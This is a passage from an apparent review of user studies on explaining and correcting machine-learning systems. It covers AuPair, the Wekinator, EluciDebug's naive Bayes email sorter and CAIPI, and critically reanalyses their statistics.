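| Average forecasting error, in rentals | 101 | 98 | not applicable |

No difference between the groups was significant. Both groups forecast better than the model, whose average error was 121 rentals, but they may have relied on common sense about cycling without learning much about the model. A study of 42 people could miss a modest benefit, and many participants hardly used the help. Still, people seem to have learned about as much from well-written answers to predictable questions as from a chat.

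Barbu and colleagues compared chat with a dashboard in a much smaller study, in which five people with healthcare backgrounds examined predictions of heart disease. Participants found the chat easier to start using, and it was clearer which patient an answer was about. With the dashboard, they could see explanations of one patient and of the whole model together. All three interviewees wanted a combination of the two. Five participants are too few to show whether users learn more from chat or a dashboard, but the comments suggest that a user might want chat for a specific question and a dashboard for exploring.

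### Answers to the wrong question

A correct answer can still leave someone with a mistaken idea of how the system works. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a classifier that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The study paired each of three questions with one explanation: "why" with a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the score, "why not" with a set of small changes that would have produced a better score, and "what if" with curves of how the score would change as one feature varied.

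Participants read each display correctly but then drew conclusions from it that it didn't support. One saw that three features had lowered the score and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". That reasoning fails in the lender example, where the missed payment lowered the score and more missed payments would lower it further. Seven participants assumed that the features in the "why not" explanation were the most important ones, but the lender's "why not" explanation includes only the missed payment, although income affected the score more. All nine participants judged importance from the shape of the "what if" curves.

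Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, and neither did a chat that supplied the right explanation for each question. Some participants thought the second explanation confirmed their first reading. Xuan and colleagues concluded that people also needed to be told why the first explanation could not support what they had inferred from it.

A study of 316 people tested this idea. Some saw only an explanation, either the "why" chart or the "what if" curves. Others could also ask questions about it in a chat, which told them when a question went beyond the explanation and why. For a third group, the chat also offered a second explanation that did answer the question. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chat. For six of these, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

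| Help before the test | All questions, "why" chart | All questions, "what if" curves | "Cannot tell" questions, "why" chart | "Cannot tell" questions, "what if" curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 49.3% | 40.1% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat that stated the limits | 61.5% | 49.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chat that also gave a second explanation | 76.0% | 72.0% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

These are large gains on a test that people took without help. They don't seem to come only from a new habit of answering "cannot tell", because accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 68% to 80% for the "why" chart. But the experiment had no group that read the same warnings and second explanations as ordinary text, so the content may have helped more than the conversation. People who used a chat also spent longer on the study, about 16 minutes versus 10. The test measured whether they understood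 the explanations, which is only part of understanding the classifier.

### What people can do with an answer

Asking questions can expose a gap in a user's mental model. If the refused applicant expects an income of £40,000 to be enough, the "what if" answer shows that it isn't, which gives the applicant a reason to rethink how the system decides. Users can also test their expectations by correcting the system, but asking is less risky because a bad guess doesn't damage the system.

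But asking these questions doesn't correct the classifier. If the missed payment was the bank's own error, the applicant can learn that it caused the refusal and that removing it would lead to approval, but the classifier will still refuse the loan. In the bicycle study, someone who noticed the mistake about wind could lower their own forecast, but they had to do it again for every windy day. The loan study also let people overrule only individual decisions, and those given explanations were less likely to do so when the advice was wrong. Some early interfaces for smart rooms put an undo command and light controls beside their "why" answers, so people could at least reverse an unwanted action.

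The commands in TalkToModel and the functions that Nguyen and colleagues provide can change a hypothetical patient or applicant but not the classifier, so they also cannot answer questions about how a different classifier would decide. An applicant who thinks the lender penalises missed payments too heavily can ask what would happen with fewer missed payments, but not with a smaller penalty. To find out, they would need to change the penalty, much as users of the email sorter EluciDebug could change how much each word counted.

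## AuPair, a music recommender that users corrected for five days

AuPair was an experimental internet radio service whose listeners could change how it chose songs. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave it to 62 people for five days and tested their understanding of it at the start and end. On average, scores did not change significantly, although the cumulative-learning hypothesis predicts that correcting a system gradually teaches people how it works. The people who did improve found the effort of correcting AuPair slightly more worthwhile. Kulesza and colleagues took this as a sign that better understanding leads to better corrections.

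### How AuPair chose songs

A listener started a station by naming an artist, such as Patti Smith, and AuPair played songs by similar artists from a library of more than 36,000 songs. It judged similarity by the words people use to describe an artist's music in places such as music charts and Facebook pages. As in YourNews, rarer words counted for more. The usual formula for such a weight is

$$\text{weight} = f \times \ln\frac{N}{n}$$

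where $f$ is how often the word appears in descriptions of the artist, $N$ is the number of artists and $n$ is the number of artists the word describes. AuPair's library had about 5,300 artists. Suppose "oldies" describes 1,000 of them and "Merseybeat", the Liverpool pop of the early 1960s, describes 10. Each mention of "oldies" then adds 1.7 to an artist's weight for that word, while each mention of "Merseybeat" adds 6.3. A listener who wants more music like the Beatles will get further by asking for Merseybeat, but is unlikely to guess this without knowing how AuPair compares artists.

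Listeners could correct a station in several ways:

- rate the current song on a five-point scale
- criticise one of the song's attributes, for example by telling AuPair that it was too mellow
- tell the station to prefer or avoid a descriptive term, such as "garage rock"
- set a limit, such as no songs from the 1980s

A rating is instance-level feedback, while preferring a term is feature-level feedback because it changes how much the term counts when AuPair compares artists. Listeners could also look up a song's details in the music database, such as its tempo or "danceability", but AuPair never explained why it had picked a song.

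### Teaching half of the listeners

Kulesza and colleagues wanted to know whether people need a sound mental model to correct a system well. They randomly assigned 32 participants to a 15-minute tutorial on how to use AuPair. The other 30 had the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how AuPair works behind the scenes. For instance, both groups learned that AuPair looks for similar artists, but only the second group learned how it weighs the words that describe them. Only one of the 62 had any previous familiarity with computer science.

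After the tutorial, participants took a test with six multiple-choice questions. Each question gave a goal, such as getting the station to play more music by artists similar to the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also reported how many of the four answers they had been able to rule out, which served as a measure of confidence. The score was

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \text{correctness}_i \times \text{confidence}_i$$

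where correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 1 to 4. Someone who was fully confident and always right scored +24, and someone who was fully confident and always wrong scored −24. A score of zero is better than chance. A person who guesses every answer with minimum confidence will be right about a quarter of the time and score −3 on average.

Over the next few days, participants used AuPair whenever they liked. The researchers asked them to spend at least two hours on it and create at least three stations, and logged what each person did. On day 5, participants took the same test again, without having learned which of their earlier answers were right.

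The researchers planned the extra tutorial by going through each action a user could take and explaining how AuPair would respond. The tutorial therefore came close to teaching the answers, so the taught group's scores may be a weaker measure of how well its members would have handled a problem the tutorial did not cover.

### What they understood on day 1 and day 5

The taught group scored significantly higher on both days. Judging from the reported test statistics, its lead was about three-quarters of a standard deviation on day 1 and nearly one on day 5. Scoring answers only as right or wrong, without confidence, gave almost the same result. The effect of fifteen minutes of teaching therefore lasted at least five days. Neither group's average changed significantly between the tests, so using and correcting AuPair had no clear effect on understanding.

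The untaught group nevertheless became more confident. On day 1, they rated their confidence in their account of how AuPair worked at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 in the taught group. By day 5, the ratings were 5.25 and 5.3. Researchers relying on these ratings would have concluded that a few days of use had helped the untaught group as much as the tutorial had helped the others. Kulesza and colleagues think the untaught participants had convinced themselves that their mistaken ideas were correct.

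The extra teaching doesn't seem to have put anyone off. The two groups found AuPair about equally demanding. When participants chose adjectives to describe it, the untaught group's complaints included "confusing" and "overwhelming", while the taught group was more likely to call it "simplistic" or "annoying".

### Whether better understanding led to better corrections

Only the listener can judge whether a station plays the right music, so Kulesza and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with their playlists and whether adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort. They compared the answers with the test scores and the logs. In the table, "improvement" means a person's day 5 score minus their day 1 score, so it is negative for those whose scores fell.

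| Comparison | Strength | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, taught group against untaught group | not reported | .129 |
| Satisfaction and final score | R² = .02 | .272 |
| Satisfaction and improvement | R² = .06 | .053 |
| Worth of the effort and improvement | R² = .07 | .041 |
| Time spent with AuPair and improvement | r = −.27 | .032 |
| Number of interactions and improvement, taught group | r = .39 | .031 |
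| Number of interactions and improvement, untaught group | r = .01 | .952 |
| Satisfaction and worth of the effort | r = .73 | < .001 |
| Satisfaction and number of interactions | r = −.13 | .293 |

Only the first row compares the randomly assigned groups, and it shows no significant difference. The taught group understood AuPair much better but was not clearly happier with the music. One reason may be that AuPair's library was small, since correcting the system couldn't add songs to it. Pandora, a commercial service at the time, had more than 80,000 artists, and one AuPair user complained that "the selection was poor".

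Later descriptions of the experiment tend to be more positive than this. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) say the extra teaching increased satisfaction, but the comparison between the groups does not show this.

The case for better understanding therefore depends on improvement, and the relationships are weak. Improvement accounted for 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort (R² = .07). It is also a noisy measure on such a short test. Changing one fully confident answer from wrong to right adds eight points, and someone who guessed badly on day 1 could appear to improve just by guessing better on day 5.

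Running nine tests also makes it more likely that at least one result is significant by chance. A standard correction for this (Bonferroni's) would require a p-value below about .006, and only the link between satisfaction and worth passes, which does not involve understanding. That correction is strict, and three other results are below .05, which is more than one would expect by chance if the tests were independent. But all three use the same improvement scores, so a chance pattern in those scores could have affected all three results.

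The logs are hard to interpret too. The count of interactions included asking for the next song and looking up a song's features, so someone who kept skipping bad songs would have a high count without correcting anything. People who improved more spent less time with AuPair, and Kulesza and colleagues took this to mean that they corrected it more efficiently. But that time included listening, so these people may have listened to less music.

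### Which way the influence ran

If the correlation in the taught group is real, people who interacted more with AuPair improved more. The cumulative-learning hypothesis predicts this, since interacting could have taught them. Kulesza and colleagues considered that explanation but favoured the reverse, that improved understanding had helped people correct AuPair. They argued that if interacting taught people, the untaught group should have shown the same correlation, but its correlation was close to zero.

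This argument holds only if the two correlations differ, and finding a significant correlation in one group but not the other doesn't show that they do. Statisticians know this problem well, and *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) states it in its title. In an example from the blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), two identical experiments give p-values of .2 and .005. The first result seems to show nothing and the second seems to be strong evidence, but they differ by only about 1.1 standard errors.

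Fisher's test compares two correlations directly. It first transforms each correlation with the inverse hyperbolic tangent (artanh), which makes its standard error depend only on the number of people. It then divides the difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(0.39) - \operatorname{artanh}(0.01)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{30-3} + \frac{1}{32-3}}} = \frac{0.412 - 0.010}{0.267} \approx 1.5$$

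This corresponds to a p-value of about .13, so the correlations do not differ significantly. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, from .03 to .66 in the taught group and from −.34 to .36 in the other group. The true correlations could be quite different or exactly the same.

A result about people's confidence with unfamiliar software has a similar weakness. Confidence rose for 22 of the 30 people in the taught group and 16 of the 32 in the untaught group. Kulesza and colleagues compared the taught group with an even split and got a p-value of .011, but comparing the two groups directly gives about .06.

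Even a clear difference between the correlations would not show that understanding came first. A listener might ask for "oldies" and hear little change, then ask for "Merseybeat" and hear a lot. Someone who has learned about word weights can see why and will choose rarer words in future, but someone who hasn't may learn nothing from hearing the same songs. Correcting AuPair would then improve understanding only in the group that had been taught about word weights, and the correlations would look just like the ones in the table.

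Kulesza and colleagues also doubted that people had learned by using AuPair, because it gave no explanations during use. The lack of explanations makes learning harder, but people can still learn from what happens after a correction. The experiment could not show whether they did, because it had no group that listened to AuPair without being able to correct it.

Rismani and colleagues have since made a similar comparison with a language model. Forty-eight people wrote a cover letter with an assistant that suggested how to continue the text. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use it, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The longer video improved people's understanding, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions or gave the assistant instructions.

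The researchers had also planted a language error in two of every five suggestions. People who had seen the longer video accepted more of the faulty suggestions, relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more mistakes. Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the assistant may have led people to trust it too much. This is plausible, but only 42% of the longer-video group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group, and the difference was reversed in a pilot with eight people. Knowing how a language model produces a sentence also doesn't help much in spotting a spelling mistake. The study is better evidence that people can learn how a system works without controlling it any differently.

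### How much an explanation should include

AuPair's taught group learned from a human instructor. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tried written explanations of a different music recommender and varied how sound and complete the explanations were. This recommender first searched the records of about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose tastes best matched five artists the participant had named, and used their listening to choose 20 artists. Then 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo, voted on which of those artists' songs the participant would like.

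Seventeen people each listened to up to eight recommended songs, with the explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the recommender had picked it. Each person's mental-model score was the number of correct statements they made during the session and on a final questionnaire, minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Explanation | Account of why it chose the song | Similar listeners shown | Flow chart of the whole process | Mental-model scores |
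|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the top four |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A single test on one feature | 15 | Yes | Second-highest average |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | No | Mostly near the bottom |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No | Among the lowest |

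The fullest explanations produced most of the best scores, with a top score of 8.4, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected them to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. One reason is that the fullest explanations included the flow chart. Participants generally found it easier to name features such as loudness than to describe the process that used them. Half of those who referred to the flow chart described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other part of the explanations.

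Fuller explanations may also leave people less to guess about. Every participant credited the recommender with information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One person read the complete list of its inputs several times and still asked whether it considered lyrics. People given either of the two high-completeness explanations made an average of 4.6 false claims about features, compared with 6.3 for the others. Those with the fullest explanations were also more inclined to believe that nothing important was missing.

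Sound but incomplete explanations did not help much. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the trees distracted these participants from the flow chart, which they consulted about half as often as people with the simplest account of each song. But the average behind this comparison seems to include participants who never received the flow chart, so it is weak evidence of distraction.

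The simplest explanation reduced the vote of 100 trees to one feature, and one participant could not understand why it kept mentioning only loudness. The three people who trusted their explanations least had all received this kind. They were right to be suspicious, because many other features also mattered. Someone who took the explanation at face value might have concentrated on loudness when trying to correct the recommender.

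Each type of explanation had only four or five participants, so these results are hypotheses to test in a larger experiment. The scoring also favoured the fullest explanations, because it gave credit for describing a process that only the flow chart set out in full. Participants could repeat what they had read without being able to predict the recommender's next choice. Better scores went with slightly lower satisfaction with the songs, the opposite of what one would hope for from AuPair. This study only asked people to explain a playlist, so it can't show whether the better mental models would have led to better corrections.

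### When repeated use teaches and when it doesn't

AuPair's flat test scores fit the six-week office study mentioned earlier, in which displays outside managers' doors showed estimates of whether the managers could be interrupted. The system based its estimates on signs such as talking and keyboard activity. Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007), in *How it Works*, interviewed eight workers before the displays went up and four times afterwards. Over the weeks, the workers dropped many of their wrong ideas about what the system could sense. They still named only about two correct sensors, as they had at the start, but those now made up a larger share of their lists.

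Their ideas about how the system combined this information hardly changed. One worker believed throughout that the manager set the display by hand. When it showed red although the manager was free, the worker assumed that the manager had finished a task and not yet pressed the key. Half of the displays, including this worker's, listed the sensor readings behind each estimate, but the worker took them for the manager's reasons for choosing that colour. Across the eight workers, the lists made no noticeable difference. Tullio and colleagues suspect that the lists were too low-level, because they named the inputs without showing how the system used them. The flow chart in the 2013 study showed how that system used its inputs.

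Tullio and colleagues had stopped the system from learning during the study, so the way it worked stayed the same. But the workers could not correct it, and they had little need to understand it when they could look at the manager's door or listen for voices. They could test their ideas only by watching, which sometimes misled them. One worker noticed that the display had not changed after a conversation in the manager's office and wrongly concluded that the system didn't use sound. Several inputs affected the estimate, so one unchanged display was poor evidence about any of them.

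People seem to have learned more from repeated use in Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman's *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (2011). Their software, the Wekinator, lets musicians train a computer to respond to gestures. A user makes several gestures and tells the software what sound or label should go with each. After a few seconds of training, the user can move and hear the result. If it is wrong, they add or delete examples and train again.

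Seven composers used the Wekinator over ten weeks, 21 students used it for a course assignment, and a professional cellist used it to build classifiers for bow movements. The students retrained their systems about four times per task. Ten of them reported learning to give clearer examples, such as tilting a motion sensor all the way instead of halfway. Some worked out that each category needed roughly the same number of examples, which nobody had taught them in class.

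For easy problems, the cellist varied the string, speed and bow position so that the classifier would work in many conditions. For difficult ones, she kept these constant so that it could pick up the difference that mattered. When a classifier kept confusing two bow strokes, she found that her technique for one of them was unclear. Correcting it improved both the classifier and her playing.

These findings are encouraging, but Fiebrink and colleagues did not test anyone's comprehension. They relied on logs, questionnaires and their own observations, and the students knew that thoughtful answers would count towards their grade. The evidence is still somewhat better than the confidence ratings of the untaught AuPair users, because Wekinator users described specific changes in what they did and ended up with systems that worked. The cellist rated six of her eight final classifiers 10 out of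 10 and the other two 9. Much of what people learned was functional knowledge of how to get good results, though balancing the categories suggests some grasp of how the software learned.

The Wekinator also made it much easier to learn from a correction. Its users supplied all the training examples themselves, knew what each gesture should do and could repeat it within seconds of retraining. AuPair's listeners had to wait for songs to play, and two hours of music is only about 30 four-minute songs, or ten for each of three stations, unless the listener skips some. If a disappointing song followed a correction, the listener might have chosen a word that was too common, an earlier rating might have outweighed the correction, or the library might have had nothing better. An explanation with each song could have helped listeners tell these causes apart. AuPair had none, but EluciDebug, the later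 email sorter in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, explained each prediction to the people correcting it.

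## EluciDebug, an email sorter that takes corrections to its reasons

EluciDebug is an experimental mail program that sorts messages into two folders and shows users which words affected each decision. Users can add words, remove them or change how much they count, and the program re-sorts the mail at once. In a 2015 experiment, EluciDebug users scored about 50% higher on a test of how the sorter worked than people who could only label messages, although part of the gap may come from how the researchers ran the test. EluciDebug's designers were responding to three earlier studies by overlapping teams, which had found that users' corrections could make a classifier worse.

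### Corrections that made earlier classifiers worse

In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (2009), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues gave 13 students printouts of emails that software had sorted into folders, with an explanation of each decision. The students could write whatever they liked on the paper to improve the sorting. If the explanation was a list of keywords, for example, they could cross out some words and give others more weight. The researchers later applied these corrections to a naive Bayes classifier, which picks the most likely folder for a message based on how often its words have appeared in each folder.

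The researchers first treated the corrections as constraints. The classifier had to ignore any word a student had removed or weakened, and count any word the student had strengthened as evidence for the student's chosen folder. On 371 new emails, accuracy was about 5% lower on average than when the classifier learned only from the students' choices of folder, and the keyword corrections lowered it for ten of the 13 students. Students tended to pick obvious words that the classifier already used, such as "enron" for a folder of news about the company Enron. Some changed too few words to make a difference, and some constraints forced the classifier into poor settings.

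The same corrections helped when Stumpf and colleagues applied them using a method they called *user co-training*. They turned each student's chosen words into a second classifier, which filed a message in the folder with the most matching words. They then used the messages that the two classifiers together sorted most confidently as extra training examples. With keyword corrections, accuracy rose for 11 of the 13 students. So a sensible correction can help or harm depending on how the software applies it, and a user who sees the results get worse may wrongly blame the correction.

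In *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues studied research transcripts, which social scientists label passage by passage, instead of email. They told nine students that a computer had labelled some transcripts, although a researcher had done it by hand, and asked them to correct the labels. At first, almost all the students thought that the computer looked for single keywords. After 20 minutes with explanations, seven thought that the order of passages mattered, up from one. However, they tended to read probabilities as fixed rules. Because no computer had labelled the transcripts, the study shows that explanations can quickly change people's ideas about a system, but not whether the new ideas are accurate.

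The team then built a working program, AutoCoder, and tested it with 74 people. Every version listed the features behind each label, and users could delete a reason or add their own. One version also showed the program's confidence in each label and how often it used that label. With this version, users' explanations improved the program by an average of 18% compared with using only the labels they had changed. The effect ranged from 33% worse to about three times as good.

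With the other versions, including one that had every display, people's explanations made no significant difference, and many of their changes did harm. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that having so many displays confused people. Even a helpful display, the chart of how often the program used each label, could mislead. It gave one person a "drive to want to teach the computer to be equal" and led them to favour one label over another.

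Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, let users correct an email sorter by changing its answers to their questions. If someone asked why a message would go to a folder, the program showed a bar for each word, which the user could drag between "required" and "forbidden". The designers rejected a method called user co-training because it combined the weight a user gave a word with one it had calculated. In earlier tests, this had frustrated people because the software didn't seem to do what they told it to. So the most accurate way to apply a correction may be a poor way to teach users what their corrections do.

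Twenty-two people used this program in pairs for 40 minutes, and each pair ran into an average of 29 difficulties. About 40% were about which of roughly 6,000 words to change, and another 28% about how a change would affect other messages. The difficulties were as common at the end of the session as at the start. This is only weak evidence against the cumulative-learning hypothesis, because people may have moved on to harder messages and nobody tested their understanding.

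Kulesza and colleagues also describe a problem they call the popularity effect, which arose when people worked on one folder at a time. The folder with the most messages came to dominate the predictions, and a few changes could send dozens of messages there by mistake. Even a valid correction to a word for a smaller folder could make this worse, so a user who judged the correction by its result would conclude that a valid correction was wrong.

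### Seven principles for explanation and correction

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* gives seven principles, three for the explanation and four for the correction.

| Principle | What it requires | How EluciDebug applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Be sound | Don't present the model as simpler than it is | Shows the effect of each word and of folder size on a prediction |
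| Be complete | Show everything the model uses | Lists every word that the sorter uses |
| Don't overwhelm | Keep explanations short and concrete | Starts with only ten words |
| Be actionable | Let users correct the explanation itself | Users drag a word's bar up or down |
| Be reversible | Let users take back a correction | Unlimited undo |
| Always honour feedback | Don't appear to ignore a correction | Keeps a correction at full strength as new labels arrive |
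| Show incremental changes | Reveal small effects as well as large ones | Arrows mark changes in confidence, and a grey background marks messages that have switched folder |

If a sorter uses thousands of words, a complete explanation of its decisions is long. Showing only the ten most important words would shorten it, but users could then correct only a small part of the evidence. Kulesza and colleagues simplified the sorter so that a short explanation could be complete. It started with the ten words that best distinguished the two folders, and raising the number to 50 brought no improvement in the designers' tests. The smaller set of words also helped with the most common difficulty in the 2011 study, because users no longer had to search through 6,000 words.

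The principles of correction are meant to keep people engaged long enough to learn. The designers expected mental models to improve over many interactions, most with only small effects. If the program showed only the messages that switched folders, most corrections would seem to do nothing. The designers cite a study of home thermostats that learn from their users, in which people stopped giving feedback when it seemed to have no effect.

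Users could also check a word before adding it, because EluciDebug showed how many messages contained it as they typed. This answered a limited "what if" question, but the count did not show which messages would change folders.

### How dragging a bar changes a prediction

Naive Bayes calculates the probability that a message $d$ belongs to a folder $c$:

$$P(c \mid d) = \frac{P(c)\,\prod_n P(w_n \mid c)^{f_n}}{P(d)}$$

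Here $P(c)$ is the folder's share of the labelled messages, $P(w_n \mid c)$ is the probability of word $w_n$ in that folder, and $f_n$ is the number of times the word appears in the message. The denominator is the same for both folders, so it doesn't affect which folder is more probable. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, although words such as "ice" and "hockey" often occur together.

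The probability of a word in a folder comes from counting:

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

$F_{wc}$ is the number of times the word appears in the folder's labelled messages. $p_{wc}$ is the number of "virtual occurrences", normally 1, that the program adds to this count. Without them, a word that had never appeared in a folder would have a probability of zero and cancel all the other evidence for that folder. EluciDebug also uses virtual occurrences to apply corrections, adding more of them when a user drags a word's bar up.

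Suppose the sorter uses ten words, which appear 40 times altogether in the hockey messages. "Stanley", from hockey's Stanley Cup, accounts for three of these. A user thinks the word should count for more and drags its bar up, which raises its virtual occurrences from 1 to 6:

$$\frac{1+3}{10+40} = .08 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{6+3}{15+40} \approx .16$$

If the word's probability in the baseball folder is .04 and the folders are the same size, EluciDebug would originally have classified a message with "Stanley" as its only listed word as hockey with a confidence of $.08/(.08+.04)$, or 67%. After the correction, the confidence is 80%.

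The correction also affects words the user has not touched, because the denominator has grown from 50 to 55. A word with seven real occurrences in the hockey folder drops from $8/50 = .16$ to $8/55 \approx .15$. If its probability in the baseball folder is also .16, the word was neutral before and now points very slightly towards baseball. Users of the 2011 program often wondered about side effects like this, which EluciDebug's arrows would at least show.

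If the virtual occurrences stayed fixed, the correction would fade as the user labelled more messages. Suppose the labelled messages grow until all the counts are ten times as large, with 30 occurrences of "Stanley" out of 400. The corrected probability would then be

$$\frac{6+30}{15+400} \approx .09,$$

and confidence would fall back to 68% if the baseball probability were still .04. To prevent this, EluciDebug keeps the ratio of virtual to real occurrences constant. It raises the virtual occurrences of "Stanley" to 60 and the total to 150, which gives $(60+30)/(150+400)$, or .16 as before.

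However, a mistaken correction also keeps its full strength, no matter how many labels contradict it. Storing corrections as Kay proposed would let later evidence outweigh the mistake, but in EluciDebug users have to notice and undo it themselves.

### What users achieved in half an hour

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. They randomly assigned 40 to the full EluciDebug and 37 to a version without explanations or word controls, which participants could correct only by labelling messages. The messages came from online discussion groups about hockey and baseball. The sorter began with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Participants had 30 minutes to make the sorter's predictions as accurate as possible.

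Accuracy here means the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier puts messages in a category where they don't belong or leaves out messages that do.

| Average per person | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | not available |
| F1 with the short word list | .85 | .77 |
| Gain in F1 per action, short word list | 0.34% | 0.16% |
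| F1 with all words | .87 | .94 |
| Gain in F1 per action, all words | 0.97% | 0.65% |

With the sorter that people actually used, EluciDebug users got better results from fewer actions. They also rated their version more helpful (4.8 out of 6, compared with 4.3) and did not find the work more demanding. Being able to name the relevant words could help a lot when someone has just set up a folder and has few examples to put in it.

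However, the comparison disadvantaged the people who could only label messages. After each label, their sorter reselected the ten most informative words and ignored the rest. The limit was meant to keep explanations short, but this group never saw an explanation. EluciDebug users could exceed the limit and finished with about 36 words on average. When the researchers retrained everyone's sorter on all the words in their labelled messages, the labels-only group scored .94 and the EluciDebug group .87.

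The second comparison also needs care, because it used only people's labels and ignored the changes EluciDebug users made to words. It therefore mostly compares 182 labelled messages with 47. The 47 labels alone produced a slightly better sorter (.87) than the same people had built with all their corrections and the short word list (.85). For accuracy alone, EluciDebug users might have done about as well with an unexplained sorter that used every word. The explanations may have helped them choose good messages to label, though. After the same number of actions, the labels-only group never did better, even when EluciDebug users had spent many of their actions on words.

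The word controls also seem to have discouraged people from labelling messages. Three EluciDebug users labelled none, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56. An interface that offers both kinds of feedback may need to show users when each is worth their time.

### What they understood about the sorter

After the half hour, participants took a test about a new sorter for messages on swimming and tennis. They saw three short messages and were told the software had been trained only on these. They predicted where it would put 12 other messages and explained why. A researcher who did not know which version each person had used marked only the reasons, since anyone could guess between two topics. The change of subject strengthened the test because people could not just repeat words they remembered from the hockey folder.

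Each test message depended on only one kind of evidence. Some contained an obvious word, such as the name of the sport. Others contained a subtle word, which happened to appear in the training messages but had no natural link to the topic. For the rest, the only evidence was the size of the folders. When three messages are split between two topics, the topic with two messages has an advantage if the words favor neither.

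| Reason for the prediction | Maximum score | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious word | 8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Subtle word | 8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Folder size | 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Total | 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The gap in total scores is large and statistically significant, but most of it comes from the subtle words. During the test, EluciDebug users had a sheet showing the important words for the new sorter in the format they had already used, so they could find many of the answers by reading it. The other group had to work out from the three messages which words might matter. EluciDebug users still had to know how to read the sheet, and a real user would have the explanation available, so the result shows that people could use it. But it is much weaker evidence of what they would have understood without it. Giving both groups the sheet would have shown how much the half hour of practice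 added.

Most people in both groups got none of the questions about folder size right, and the difference between the groups was not significant. EluciDebug had explained folder size with a chart beside every prediction. Users could not edit that chart, though they could drag the bars for words. People may have learned only the part they could correct, but there are other possible explanations. The sheet in the test showed words, and the two folders had started with five messages each, so folder size may have had little visible effect. The chart may also have been easy to overlook.

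Kulesza and colleagues report that people who understood the sorter better also ended up with more accurate ones, with a rank correlation of .282 across all 77 participants. But EluciDebug users scored higher on both measures, which is enough to produce a correlation. If understanding and accuracy were unrelated within each group, the overall correlation would equal the product of each measure's correlation with group membership. The reported test statistics imply values of about .56 for understanding and .59 for accuracy with the short word list:

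$$.56 \times .59 \approx .33$$

The observed correlation is slightly smaller than this, so it gives no evidence that people who understood more built better sorters than others using the same version.

Because the labels-only group had neither explanations nor word controls, any real gain in understanding could have come from reading the explanations alone. Participants also took the test only once, so their scores can't show whether understanding grew from one correction to the next. In later experiments on the same email task, some people saw explanations but couldn't give feedback, while others gave feedback without seeing explanations.

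### When the model is too complex to explain in full

EluciDebug could give complete explanations because its sorter used one number per word and folder, plus the folder sizes. A large neural network can't be described so briefly. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) reviewed 15 studies in which people used explanations to correct language-processing software. They note that soundness and completeness are especially hard to achieve with complex models. Only two of the 15 studies used pretrained language models, which already dominated the field.

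The studies applied people's corrections in three main ways. Some changed the model's parameters directly, as EluciDebug does, which is fast but requires parameters that people can understand. Some altered the training process, as user co-training does. Others changed the training data and retrained the model, which works with any model because nobody needs to know which parameters to adjust.

Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting used this last approach in CAIPI, which they describe in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. It gets its explanations from a separate tool, LIME, which can explain one prediction of almost any classifier. LIME creates many variations of the example, for instance by leaving out different words, and records how the predictions change. It then fits a simple formula to these results and reports the words or image regions with the most weight. CAIPI repeats a short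 cycle:

1. The classifier selects an unlabelled example that should be informative and predicts its label.
2. LIME highlights the parts that seem to have mattered most.
3. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that part.
4. CAIPI makes copies of the example in which the marked part varies and the label stays the same.
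5. It adds the copies to the training data and retrains the classifier.

Suppose a classifier correctly files a message under hockey but relies on the word "regards", because one hockey fan signs every message that way. A user who could only correct labels could not fix this, because the label is already right. With CAIPI, the user marks "regards" as irrelevant, and the program adds copies of the message to the training data with other words in place of "regards". These copies have the hockey label without the word "regards", which should make the classifier rely on the word less.

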